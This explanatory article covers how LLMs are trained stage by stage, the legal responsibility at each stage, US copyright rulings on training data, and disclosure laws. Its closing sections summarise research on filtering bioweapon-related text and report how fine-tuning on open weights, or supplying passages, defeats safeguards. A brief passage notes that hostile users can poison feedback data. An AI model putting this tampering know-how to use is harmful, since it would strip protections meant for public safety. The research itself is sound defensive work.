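# How large language models are trained, stage by stage, and where oversight and legal liability arise

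## The stages of training and the kinds of responsibility

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. Developers, the companies that train models ("providers" in EU law), do this in stages. Each stage has its own data, workforce and records, so anyone who wants to correct a model or sue over one has to know which stage is involved.

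The usual sequence of training stages goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with bringing reinforcement learning to language models at scale. The basic sequence is still in use, but other models now do much of the work that people once did.

### From web text to a customer's chatbot

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot with 70 billion weights (engineers usually call them parameters) on 15 trillion tokens of text. The developer is fictional, but a group of Swiss public institutions released a model on this scale, Apertus 1.0, in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor stage by stage.

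The developer first assembles a corpus, mostly web pages, with code, books and scientific papers mixed in. Pretraining runs the model through this text. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program shifts the weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher one. Written out, pretraining pushes up the sum

$$\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

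in which $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nobody has to label anything. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Mozilla, in an explainer from the GPT-4 period, points out that a base model given the question "What is Mozilla?" might carry on with "What is Firefox?" It may also have stored some passages so firmly that it can reproduce them, which is memorisation.

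To get the model to respond to a question with an answer instead of more questions, the developer collects demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. They are produced by annotators, who are paid to write or judge such text. Training an existing model further on a small, chosen set like this is called fine-tuning. The sum is the same as before, except that it includes only the tokens of the answer.

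Many prompts have several acceptable answers, and the developer wants the model to give the better ones. It pays a vendor whose annotators read two answers to a prompt and mark the better one, a judgement called a comparison. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any answer. In reinforcement learning, the future chatbot generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights towards answers that scored well. The developer may then train the model again on generated data, which is text produced by this model or another. Training on text from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation.

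Finally, the developer opens the chatbot to the public and sells access to businesses. One customer, a pharmacy chain, fine-tunes the model on its records of customers' questions. The chain is a deployer, a company that puts a model to use, and fine-tuning also makes it a trainer in a small way.

The table lists what each training stage leaves for a supervisor or a court to examine. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training.

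| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does the work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Corpus | Base model | Developer's engineers, often using text that others collected | Source lists, filtering scripts, logs, checkpoints |
| Demonstrations | Prompts with model answers | A model that responds to requests | Annotators or another model; engineers run the training | The examples, the writing instructions, a checkpoint |
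| Rankings | Two or more answers per prompt | Comparisons | A vendor's annotators or an AI judge | The comparisons, the guidelines, the vendor contract |
| Reward model | Comparisons | A scoring model | Developer's engineers | Its weights and test results |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a source of scores | A model that scores higher | Developer's engineers | Sampled answers with scores, settings, a checkpoint |
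| Retraining on generated data | Text from this or another model | A revised model or a successor | Developer's engineers, with another company's model | Name of the generating model, prompts, filters, licence |
| Release | Final checkpoint | Chatbot, paid access or downloadable weights | Developer's product, safety and legal staff | Test reports, documentation, terms of use, sign-off |
| Customer's fine-tuning | Customer's examples | A changed model | Customer, often on the developer's servers | Customer's dataset, changed weights, contract |

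These records can be lost. While Xu and colleagues were building Apertus 1.5, an automatic deletion rule on their computing cluster erased parts of the prepared corpus. They could rebuild it because they had kept the script that produced each dataset. Without those scripts, a developer would have had no reliable way to show what went into the trained model.

Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to publish. *Post-training* is all the training that follows the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model, could follow the change stage by stage for three of its six base models because their developers had released a checkpoint after every stage. Two of the three came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and one from the Apertus group.

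### The size of each stage

Ai2 has also published the most useful figures on the relative size of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the tokens, days and dollars used to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents newer models, but they are only base models, so *Olmo 3* remains the better guide to the whole sequence. The figures below are for the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

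| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | Amount of data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | About 44 days |
| "Midtraining" on selected text, strong in maths and code | 100 billion tokens per run, two runs | About 1.5 days |
| Training on long documents | 100 billion tokens | About 1 day |
| Demonstrations | 2.25 million examples | About 2 days |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 pairs | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days |
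| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | About 5 days |

The whole run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the cost of the earlier research, in which the team worked out its training recipe on smaller models. Apertus 1.5, which is closer in size to the fictional developer's model, used 3.7 million text demonstrations, 349,300 reinforcement learning prompts and 245,898 preference pairs. A purchase of a few hundred thousand comparisons from the vendor would be consistent with those figures.

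Pretraining uses far more data and costs far more than the later stages, but a stage's size doesn't show how much it influences the model's behaviour. After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1. By the team's figures, this took around 4,700 chip-days, compared with roughly 43,000 for building the base model. The model's score on the team's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while a measure of general chat quality fell by five points. The extra training repeated the same set of prompts, so someone who audited only the datasets would find no difference between the two models.

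### What other models now do

In the 2022 sequence, people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Yang and colleagues list several methods that developers have added. Rewards can come from a rule, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek popularised this approach with its R1 model. A language model can supply the preferences in place of annotators, or score answers directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers without building a reward model.

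Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 both largely use this newer method. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took one answer to each prompt from Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and one from the version with 0.6 billion, and counted the larger model's answer as better without having a person or a model compare the two. The Apertus team gathered answers from 24 models, had another Qwen model rate them from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and obedience to instructions, and paired the best and worst answers to each prompt. With these methods there is no annotator to interview, so questions about the rankings go to whoever chose the judging model and wrote its instructions. The fictional developer and its vendor use the older method, which leaves more people to question and more contracts to read.

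The order of the stages also varies. Olmo 3 was trained on preference pairs before reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 was trained on them afterward. A finished model may also combine more than one training run. Ai2's checkpoint after training on demonstrations is a weighted average of two checkpoints that engineers trained with different settings.

Models now write so much of the training data that the sequence is a loop, with earlier models helping to train later ones. An Olmo 2 model generated exercises on long documents for Olmo 3, and DeepSeek R1 and an Alibaba model wrote many of Olmo 3's demonstrations. Such text can carry traces of the earlier model. Xu and colleagues found that some answers in a public set of conversations still contained the name of EuroLLM, an unrelated model, and they had a pool of other models write new answers under the Apertus name. A bad habit of reasoning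 would be much harder to find than a wrong name, which is easy to search for.

Users also contribute training data. About 76,000 of Olmo 3's demonstrations start from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Feedback on a released chatbot can also go straight into the next round of training. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that hostile users can plant material in this feedback, which then spreads from one version to the next. An inquiry into one model's behaviour may therefore lead to another company's model, or to the chat logs of people who never knew they were contributing.

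### Oversight, accountability and liability

People often use "oversight", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, but in a training sequence different parties can hold each of these responsibilities. Oversight is the ability to see what a training stage is doing and to correct or stop it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision and answer for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or repair, which a court or regulator can enforce.

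Suppose the vendor's annotators tend to prefer answers that name a dose over answers that send the user to a pharmacist. The reward model reproduces this tendency, and reinforcement learning strengthens it. Later, the pharmacy chain's assistant gives a patient a dangerous dose. The developer's training team had oversight, since it could read the annotators' comparisons and halt the training run. The executive who approved the release is accountable for it, but may never have looked at the comparisons. The patient sues the pharmacy chain, which may well be liable even though it had no access to the comparisons. Whether the chain can recover damages from the developer depends on their contract and local law.

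Batzolis and colleagues find this gap in the rules themselves. They mapped the EU's AI Act and two general frameworks for managing AI risk onto the stages of a model's life, and identified three handoffs of responsibility: from the people who prepare the data to those who train the model, from the trainers to those who distribute it, and from provider to deployer. No outside body checks that the data team's records are complete before training starts. The deployer takes on duties such as human oversight and logging, typically without being able to see the choices made at earlier stages.

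They also sorted 33 provisions by what each one requires. Of the eleven that concern data and model building, ten shape decisions. All 22 that apply later, from documentation to use, require evidence such as technical files, logs or incident reports. A company can therefore meet every later requirement even if nobody verified its early choices. They did the sorting themselves and admit that other analysts might place some provisions differently. They also overstate their case when they call enforcement "absent" at the early stages, because their own table lists the summary of training data that the AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. But a summary of the corpus would not have helped the pharmacy chain, because its trouble began with the rankings.

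Mozilla put the problem more bluntly, asking whether the company that pretrained a model or the one that fine-tuned it is to blame if the chatbot makes racist remarks. The law has no single answer, because there are several possible claims and they apply to different parties.

A novelist whose book is in the corpus could allege copyright infringement, which is copying or distributing a protected work without permission or a legal exception. Someone whose medical history appears in an answer has a complaint under data protection law, which limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Breach of contract is failure to keep a legally binding promise, which may be in the vendor's agreement, the pharmacy chain's agreement, or the terms of use of a model that supplied generated data. Negligence is harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them.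 A product defect claim depends on whether the product was less safe than people may reasonably expect, and in many legal systems the injured person need not prove carelessness. Breach of a regulatory duty is failure to do what a statute or regulator requires, such as keeping technical documentation, whether or not anyone is harmed. Some of these duties apply only above a set amount of training computation.

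## Acquiring the pretraining text lawfully

The fictional developer needs 15 trillion tokens of text before pretraining can start, and other people own the copyright in most of it. Copyright lets an author, or a publisher who has bought the rights, decide who may copy a work. It covers blog posts as well as novels, and it begins when the author writes the work down. The developer therefore needs permission or a legal exception for every copy it makes of this copyrighted text.

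### From the source to the training set

Suppose the developer gets its text in four ways. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, collects news articles and forum posts. Its staff buy and scan printed books. It pays a publisher for a licence to a magazine archive. One engineer downloads 200,000 novels from a shadow library, a website that gives away pirated books.

Each route raises a different legal problem. A web page may be free to read, but its owner hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company keep a copy, and the site's terms may forbid crawling. Someone who buys a paper book may resell it, but the sale doesn't include a right to scan it. A licence permits only what the contract covers, so the developer should check whether the magazine publisher agreed to the training of one model or of its successors too. A download from the shadow library is itself an unauthorised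 copy. If the engineer uses file-sharing software, the program may also upload pieces of the books to strangers, which is distribution.

Text from all four routes then goes through much the same process. The developer stores the raw files, extracts the text, removes menus and duplicates, converts the rest into tokens, and sends a copy to the machines that run the training. A single novel could easily exist in five versions by then, and the model's weights may contain another if the model has memorised long passages.

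*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) treats this process as a supply chain with eight stages: creating works, turning them into data files, compiling the files into a dataset, training a base model, fine-tuning it, deploying it, generating outputs, and "alignment", which here means adjusting the model in response to ratings. Companies and users make choices with legal consequences at every stage, and a choice at one stage can affect what is lawful at another. For example, whether a chatbot's output is lawful can depend on how somebody assembled the training data. The developer's lawyers therefore have to consider the download, the stored file and the training copy separately, because a court may excuse one and not another.

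### The four fair use factors

In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. The law firm Reed Smith describes it as a safety valve for copying that serves the public interest. Courts weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copying is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original.
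2. The nature of the original. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. The amount copied, compared with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the original, including markets for licences that the owner could reasonably expect to sell.

When a developer trains on a novel, the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, favours the novelist because fiction is creative. The third, the amount copied, usually matters less than it seems to, because a developer that copies the whole book can answer that training on half of it would work less well. Most of the dispute is about the first factor, the purpose of the use, and the fourth, its effect on the market. The developer will argue that it copied the book to learn how language works, a very different purpose from reading it for pleasure. The novelist will answer that the chatbot can now write competing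 novels. Neither argument has much bearing on whether the developer may keep a pirated copy on its servers after training ends.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

That last problem cost Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, $1.5 billion. Beginning in 2021, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of print copies, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept both sets of files in a permanent central library, and its engineers chose books from it for training. Three authors sued the company.

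On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in Northern California, ruled separately on three uses of the authors' books. He held that training on them was fair use because it was highly transformative and the authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He said their complaint that Claude would produce competing books could equally be made about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy and saved space. But he held that keeping the pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic could have bought those books and meant to keep them whether or not it ever trained on them. Buying a copy later didn't remove liability for the earlier download, though it might reduce the damages.

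Alsup analysed training separately from the storage of pirated copies, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains. Anthropic won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated copies in its library. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* summarises the ruling as permission to train on legally purchased books but not on illegal ones. That is sensible advice for a developer, but it is not the distinction Alsup made.

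The trial was risky for Anthropic because US law lets the owner of a registered work claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 482,000 books the settlement covers, damages would have been about $360 million at the minimum rate and about $72 billion at the maximum. The parties agreed on roughly $3,000 a book, four times the minimum.

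Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to JURIST, she rejected objections that the amount was too low, and Anthropic's lawyers told her that more than 91 percent of the relevant authors had claimed their payments. The authors' lawyers receive over $100 million from the fund, which is at least $200 per book. Objectors have appealed, and class settlements usually aren't paid until appeals are over.

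Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it doesn't have to delete any model. In return, the authors gave up their claims over its past conduct with the listed books. They did not license future training or release claims about Claude's output, so a novelist who takes the money can still sue if Claude reproduces her chapters. Anthropic had downloaded about fifteen files for every book in the settlement. The other files were duplicates or books that failed to meet conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so many owners got nothing.

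### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, decided a similar case in favour of Meta, which had used shadow libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but disagreed with Alsup about its effect on the market. He considered three ways training might hurt the thirteen authors who had sued. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but the experts could not get it to produce more than about 50 words of any of them. The second was that the authors might lose licence fees for training, but he thought this argument circular because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee. The third was that models would flood the market with competing books, an effect now known as market dilution, and he thought this argument could often win. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren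 because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in very little time.

Meta won because the authors had barely raised dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. The decision bound only the thirteen authors who sued, and Chhabria warned that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general. Better-prepared plaintiffs could win on similar facts.

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use from training, whereas Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for. The pirated source therefore didn't decide Chhabria's case by itself, and he left a separate claim about uploading through file-sharing for later. The fictional developer's 200,000 novels would probably be infringing copies under Alsup's approach, even if the training was fair use. Under Chhabria's, whether they infringed would depend largely on the evidence of market harm.

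### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Trial judges don't bind one another, so lawyers waited for an appeals court to rule on AI training. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first to do so. On 29 September 2026, it ruled against the AI company Ross Intelligence in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion.

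Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service for searching court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in a decision, each linked to the relevant passage. The startup Ross set out to build a rival that would answer plain-language questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. Nobody owns the copyright in those opinions, but Ross had to train its system to match questions with the passages that answered them.

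Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. These memos look more like the rankings annotators now produce for training after pretraining than like a pretraining corpus, so a developer should check the sources of its later datasets as carefully as those of its pretraining text.

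Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording the memo questions closely resembled. The trial judge compared the texts one by one and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that the writers had copied 2,243 of the headnotes. By the time of the appeal, Ross no longer disputed the copying or its responsibility for its contractor's actions.

Ross argued that headnotes were too close to the court opinions to deserve copyright, but the judges disagreed. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes a passage in which Montgomery-Reeves reasoned that editors had to choose which facts and reasoning to include so that each headnote made sense without the opinion. These choices met copyright law's low standard of originality.

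On fair use, the court focused on the product rather than the training. Westlaw used headnotes to help lawyers find the law, and Ross used them to build a product for the same purpose. Training was an intermediate step that, in the court's view, made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, analyzes the opinion factor by factor and explains how the judges dealt with earlier cases that had allowed copying. Google could scan whole libraries because its search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. Software companies could copy rivals' code when they had no other way to make programs work together. Ross, by contrast, could have written its own questions from millions of free opinions, but used the headnotes because it was easier.

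Ross lost one more fair use factor on appeal than it had at trial. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had decided the first and fourth factors for Thomson Reuters and the second and third for Ross. The appeals court decided the third for Thomson Reuters as well. Ross argued that it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, about ten times the 2,243 that Bibas ruled on. But the judges asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and it had, because the opinions were available for free. On the fourth factor, Ross had openly set out to replace Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Ross had closed five years before it lost the appeal, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

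### How far Ross reaches

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages instead of writing new text. She called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, though outsiders had treated it as much more. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten briefs from supporters of Ross, including library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and twelve from supporters of Thomson Reuters, including film studios, record companies and publishers.

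Rightsholders read the decision broadly. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees it as a warning to companies that make chatbots. Critics think the court was wrong even about search engines. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The legal scholar Matthew Sag criticised the trial ruling on different grounds in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Courts had previously allowed companies to copy whole works internally so that computers could analyse them, and Sag found little in Bibas's reasoning to explain why Ross was different, except that Ross and Westlaw both retrieved court opinions.

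The appeals court made that similarity central, which limits the decision's reach. A general chatbot trained on billions of pages doesn't compete with most of them the way Ross competed with Westlaw. But suppose the fictional developer trained on a publisher's drug summaries and sold its chatbot to pharmacies as a cheaper replacement for that publisher's database. A court could apply much of the reasoning in *Ross* directly, even though the chatbot writes new sentences. The same appeals court has not opposed all copying. Before *Ross*, it refused to stop a company called UpCodes from posting technical standards that governments had adopted into law. Reed Smith explains that UpCodes was likely to win on fair use.

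### The OpenAI case

The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of lawsuits against OpenAI together. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found the main question still unsettled on 5 November 2026. OpenAI had asked Stein to rule without a trial that its training was fair use, and publishers who assert rights in 10.8 million works were awaiting his decision, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that argues for fair use, calls the case the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the issue.

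The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues in its brief that training serves no transformative purpose and that a healthy market for training licences already exists, so unlicensed copying causes real losses. Sag (2026) argues in his amicus brief that training is profoundly transformative and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Both could be right about licensing, because a newspaper with a large archive can negotiate with OpenAI, but nobody can negotiate with the author of every forum post. A judge could therefore count lost licensing fees against a developer for copying the newspaper but not for copying the forum posts.

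They also disagree about piracy. The Copyright Alliance wants knowing use of pirated sources to weigh heavily against fair use. Sag accepts that lawful access may matter to the fourth factor in some cases, but denies that acquiring the books is a distinct use. Alsup and Chhabria differ on the same point. Sag also resists Chhabria's idea of dilution, arguing that copyright protects individual works and that dilution is a speculative harm to authors as a group. He leaves room for a narrower claim of "indirect expressive substitution". A novelist would be wise to bring evidence that readers are buying AI-written books instead of hers, since sales figures for the whole book trade may not be enough.

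Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected early tests of the *Ross* reasoning in other AI cases. Judge Stein sits in a different circuit and so doesn't have to follow it.

### Duties to disclose sources

A novelist can't sue over the copying of her book if she doesn't know about it. Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their sources, but neither requires them to list every work.

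The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training content. Both duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, the provider must name large public datasets, state whether it licensed data, and give details of its crawlers. It must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it crawled, by amount of content, though smaller companies may list less. A novelist could learn from the summary that the provider had crawled a particular website, but probably not whether her book was on it.

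The copyright policy matters because Europe has no general fair use defence. A 2019 directive instead permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, if the user has lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. The policy must set out how the provider finds and respects these reservations. A website can make a reservation in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. The provider may therefore need permission to use a page in Europe when it would claim fair use in America.

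Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must state the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law covers systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Fine-tuning that materially changes a system counts as a substantial modification, so the pharmacy chain in the earlier example may also have to publish a summary.

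Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law was too vague to follow, would take its trade secrets without compensation, and would force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Complying with either law doesn't make the copying lawful. A plaintiff may even get her first evidence from a truthful summary, and a false one could lead to a second claim.

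### Keeping a record and choosing a source

The developer can write both summaries from the same internal record, provided that it starts the record when it acquires the text. Scripts like those that saved the Apertus corpus are not enough, because they can't prove that anyone had permission to use the text. A useful record would have these entries for each source:

| Entry | What to keep |
|---|---|
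| Origin | Web address or seller, date, method of collection, and identifiers such as ISBNs for books |
| Collector | The employee or contractor who obtained the text, and the instructions they had |
| Legal basis | Licence, receipt, proof that copyright has expired, or a written fair use analysis |
| Owner's conditions | The site's terms and robots.txt file as they stood on the day of collection |
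| Copies | Where each raw, cleaned and tokenised version is, and who can open it |
| Use | The datasets, training runs and models that included the text |
| Deletion | What the developer deleted, when and why, with a list of the files |

The record should name whoever collected the text because, as *Ross* shows, a developer may be held responsible for how a contractor obtained it. The fair use analysis should also explain why free or licensed text would not have been adequate. The deletion entry needs particular care because a developer that finds pirated books on its servers will want to remove them, but once it expects a lawsuit, it must preserve evidence. It should cut off access to the files and take legal advice before it erases anything.

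Licensing gives the most certainty, as long as the contract covers storage, training and later models, and the seller owns the rights. It also costs the most and can't supply the whole corpus. Public-domain text, on which copyright has expired or never existed, is safer than relying on fair use and usually free, but there isn't enough of it. In 2025 Harvard's library released almost a million public-domain books containing about 242 billion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the 15 trillion the fictional developer needs. The same year, researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI combined public-domain text with openly licensed text, which anyone may reuse on stated conditions. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on up to two trillion tokens of it, and these performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size. That is encouraging for small models, but the fictional developer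 would have to repeat the text many times or find more elsewhere.

Most large developers will therefore rely on fair use for much of the open web and accept that an appeals court may later rule against them. The pirated novels are much easier to avoid. Buying 200,000 second-hand paperbacks at $10 each would have cost the developer $2 million plus scanning, and under *Bartz* it would have had a good argument that both the scanning and the training were fair use. At the rate in the Anthropic settlement, the same number of pirated novels would cost it $600 million.

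## Filtering the text and running pretraining

The fictional developer has to clean its text before training on it. Raw web pages contain spam, filler, many copies of the same text and some material that no chatbot should reproduce. Engineers filter the pages with a series of programs and read only a tiny sample of the result themselves.

### From raw pages to a training mix

Engineers usually remove duplicates early so that later programs have less text to process. One program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one copy of those whose fingerprints match. Another compares overlapping runs of words to find near-copies, such as one news story under several headlines. Suppose 3,000 pharmacy websites carry the leaflet for a medicine, and most still show last year's maximum dose. Deduplication may leave one leaflet, which could be the old version unless the engineers wrote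 a rule to keep the newest.

To judge quality, engineers collect text they regard as good, such as encyclopedia articles, and train a small classifier to distinguish it from random web pages. The classifier scores every document, and the engineers discard those that score below a cut-off. "Quality" means resemblance to the chosen examples, so a nurse's blunt but accurate forum post may well score badly.

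Other filters look for text that is illegal to hold or dangerous to teach a model. Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, so the developer should block known sources before its crawler downloads anything. Pattern-matching programs can find phone numbers and patient identifiers. To filter out dangerous skills, Beam's developers exclude collections of software exploits, malware source code, and practical guidance for attackers (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

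Engineers then decide how much of each source to train the model on. If the developer wants medical text to make up 5 percent of its 15 trillion tokens but has only 150 billion tokens of it, the model will train on that text five times. Developers often settle such questions with trial runs, and a difference of two or three points in a test score can determine what a model trains on for months. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that reads both images and text, engineers compared three schedules with the same total amount of image data. Mixing in 10 percent images from the start gave a text-knowledge score of 45.5, compared with 43.1 when they added images only late in training, at 50 percent.

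### The loss and the cost of the run

Engineers follow pretraining through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text. It is the sum from the first section with a minus sign, divided by the number of tokens $T$:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

If each word in "take with food" is one token, a model might give "take" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, "with" 0.25 after "take", and "food" 0.5 after "take with". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.39 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, about 2.00. If adjusting the weights raises the probability of "food" to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.94. The formula doesn't measure whether the advice is sound, so if the corpus had contained "take with vodka", training would have made "vodka" more likely in the same way.

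A simple rule estimates the computation for the whole run: six operations for each weight and each token. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. With $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, the fictional developer's run comes to

$$C\approx 6ND=6\times(70\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=6.3\times10^{24}$$

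The same rule gives about $1.06\times10^{24}$ operations for Olmo 3, whose pretraining took about 44 days on 1,024 chips. At that speed, the developer would need about 260 days on the same cluster, or 44 days on one six times as large. Either way, the run would cost roughly $13 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rule leaves out failed runs and earlier trials, but it is accurate enough to predict whether a run will cross a legal threshold. It also helps estimate the cost of correcting a bad filter, because the only sure way to remove a document's influence from a finished model is to retrain without it.

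### How a two-step filter works

A good classifier is slow and expensive to run over billions of documents, so engineers screen the documents with a crude test first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the corpus. The rest went to a classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. According to EleutherAI's companion post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist had about 6,000 terms and the corpus had more than 400 million documents. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips and added less than 1 percent to the computation for training.

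The engineers must choose how readily the classifier should flag documents. In a hypothetical set of one million documents, 1,000 are hazardous. The blocklist flags 80,000, including 950 of the hazardous ones.

| Setting | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything the blocklist flags | 50 | 79,050 |
| Classifier with a cautious cut-off | 100 | 8,000 |
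| Classifier with a lenient cut-off | 300 | 800 |

The classifier can't catch the 50 documents that the blocklist missed, because it never receives them. Even at the cautious setting, about nine in ten of the removed documents are harmless, and many of those would be about vaccines, infections or poisoning, which a pharmacy's customers ask about. At the average document length in the EleutherAI corpus, the fictional developer has about 12 billion documents. A filter that misses 100 hazardous documents in every million it screens would leave 1.2 million of them in the training data.

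O'Brien and colleagues strongly preferred removing too much text to removing too little. One of their filters discarded a flagged document even if the classifier scored it just over 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they raised the cut-off to 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, while the blocklist alone removed 8.42 percent.

### What filtering did in Deep Ignorance

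The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested whether such a filter gives lasting protection. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. They then measured what they call proxy knowledge, which is knowledge of virology and laboratory methods that relates to biological weapons but is harmless enough to put in a public test.

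Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining can do about as well on such tests. Filtering did better when the team tampered with the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and fine-tune it. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid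 "circuit breaking", a later-stage method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They suspect good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the public biology dataset they used is part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make.

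Filtering also gave no protection when the models were given a passage containing the relevant fact, so a chatbot could use web search to find what was filtered out of its training text. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A developer that keeps its weights private could still give vetted researchers the filtered information, through a database that other customers can't open.

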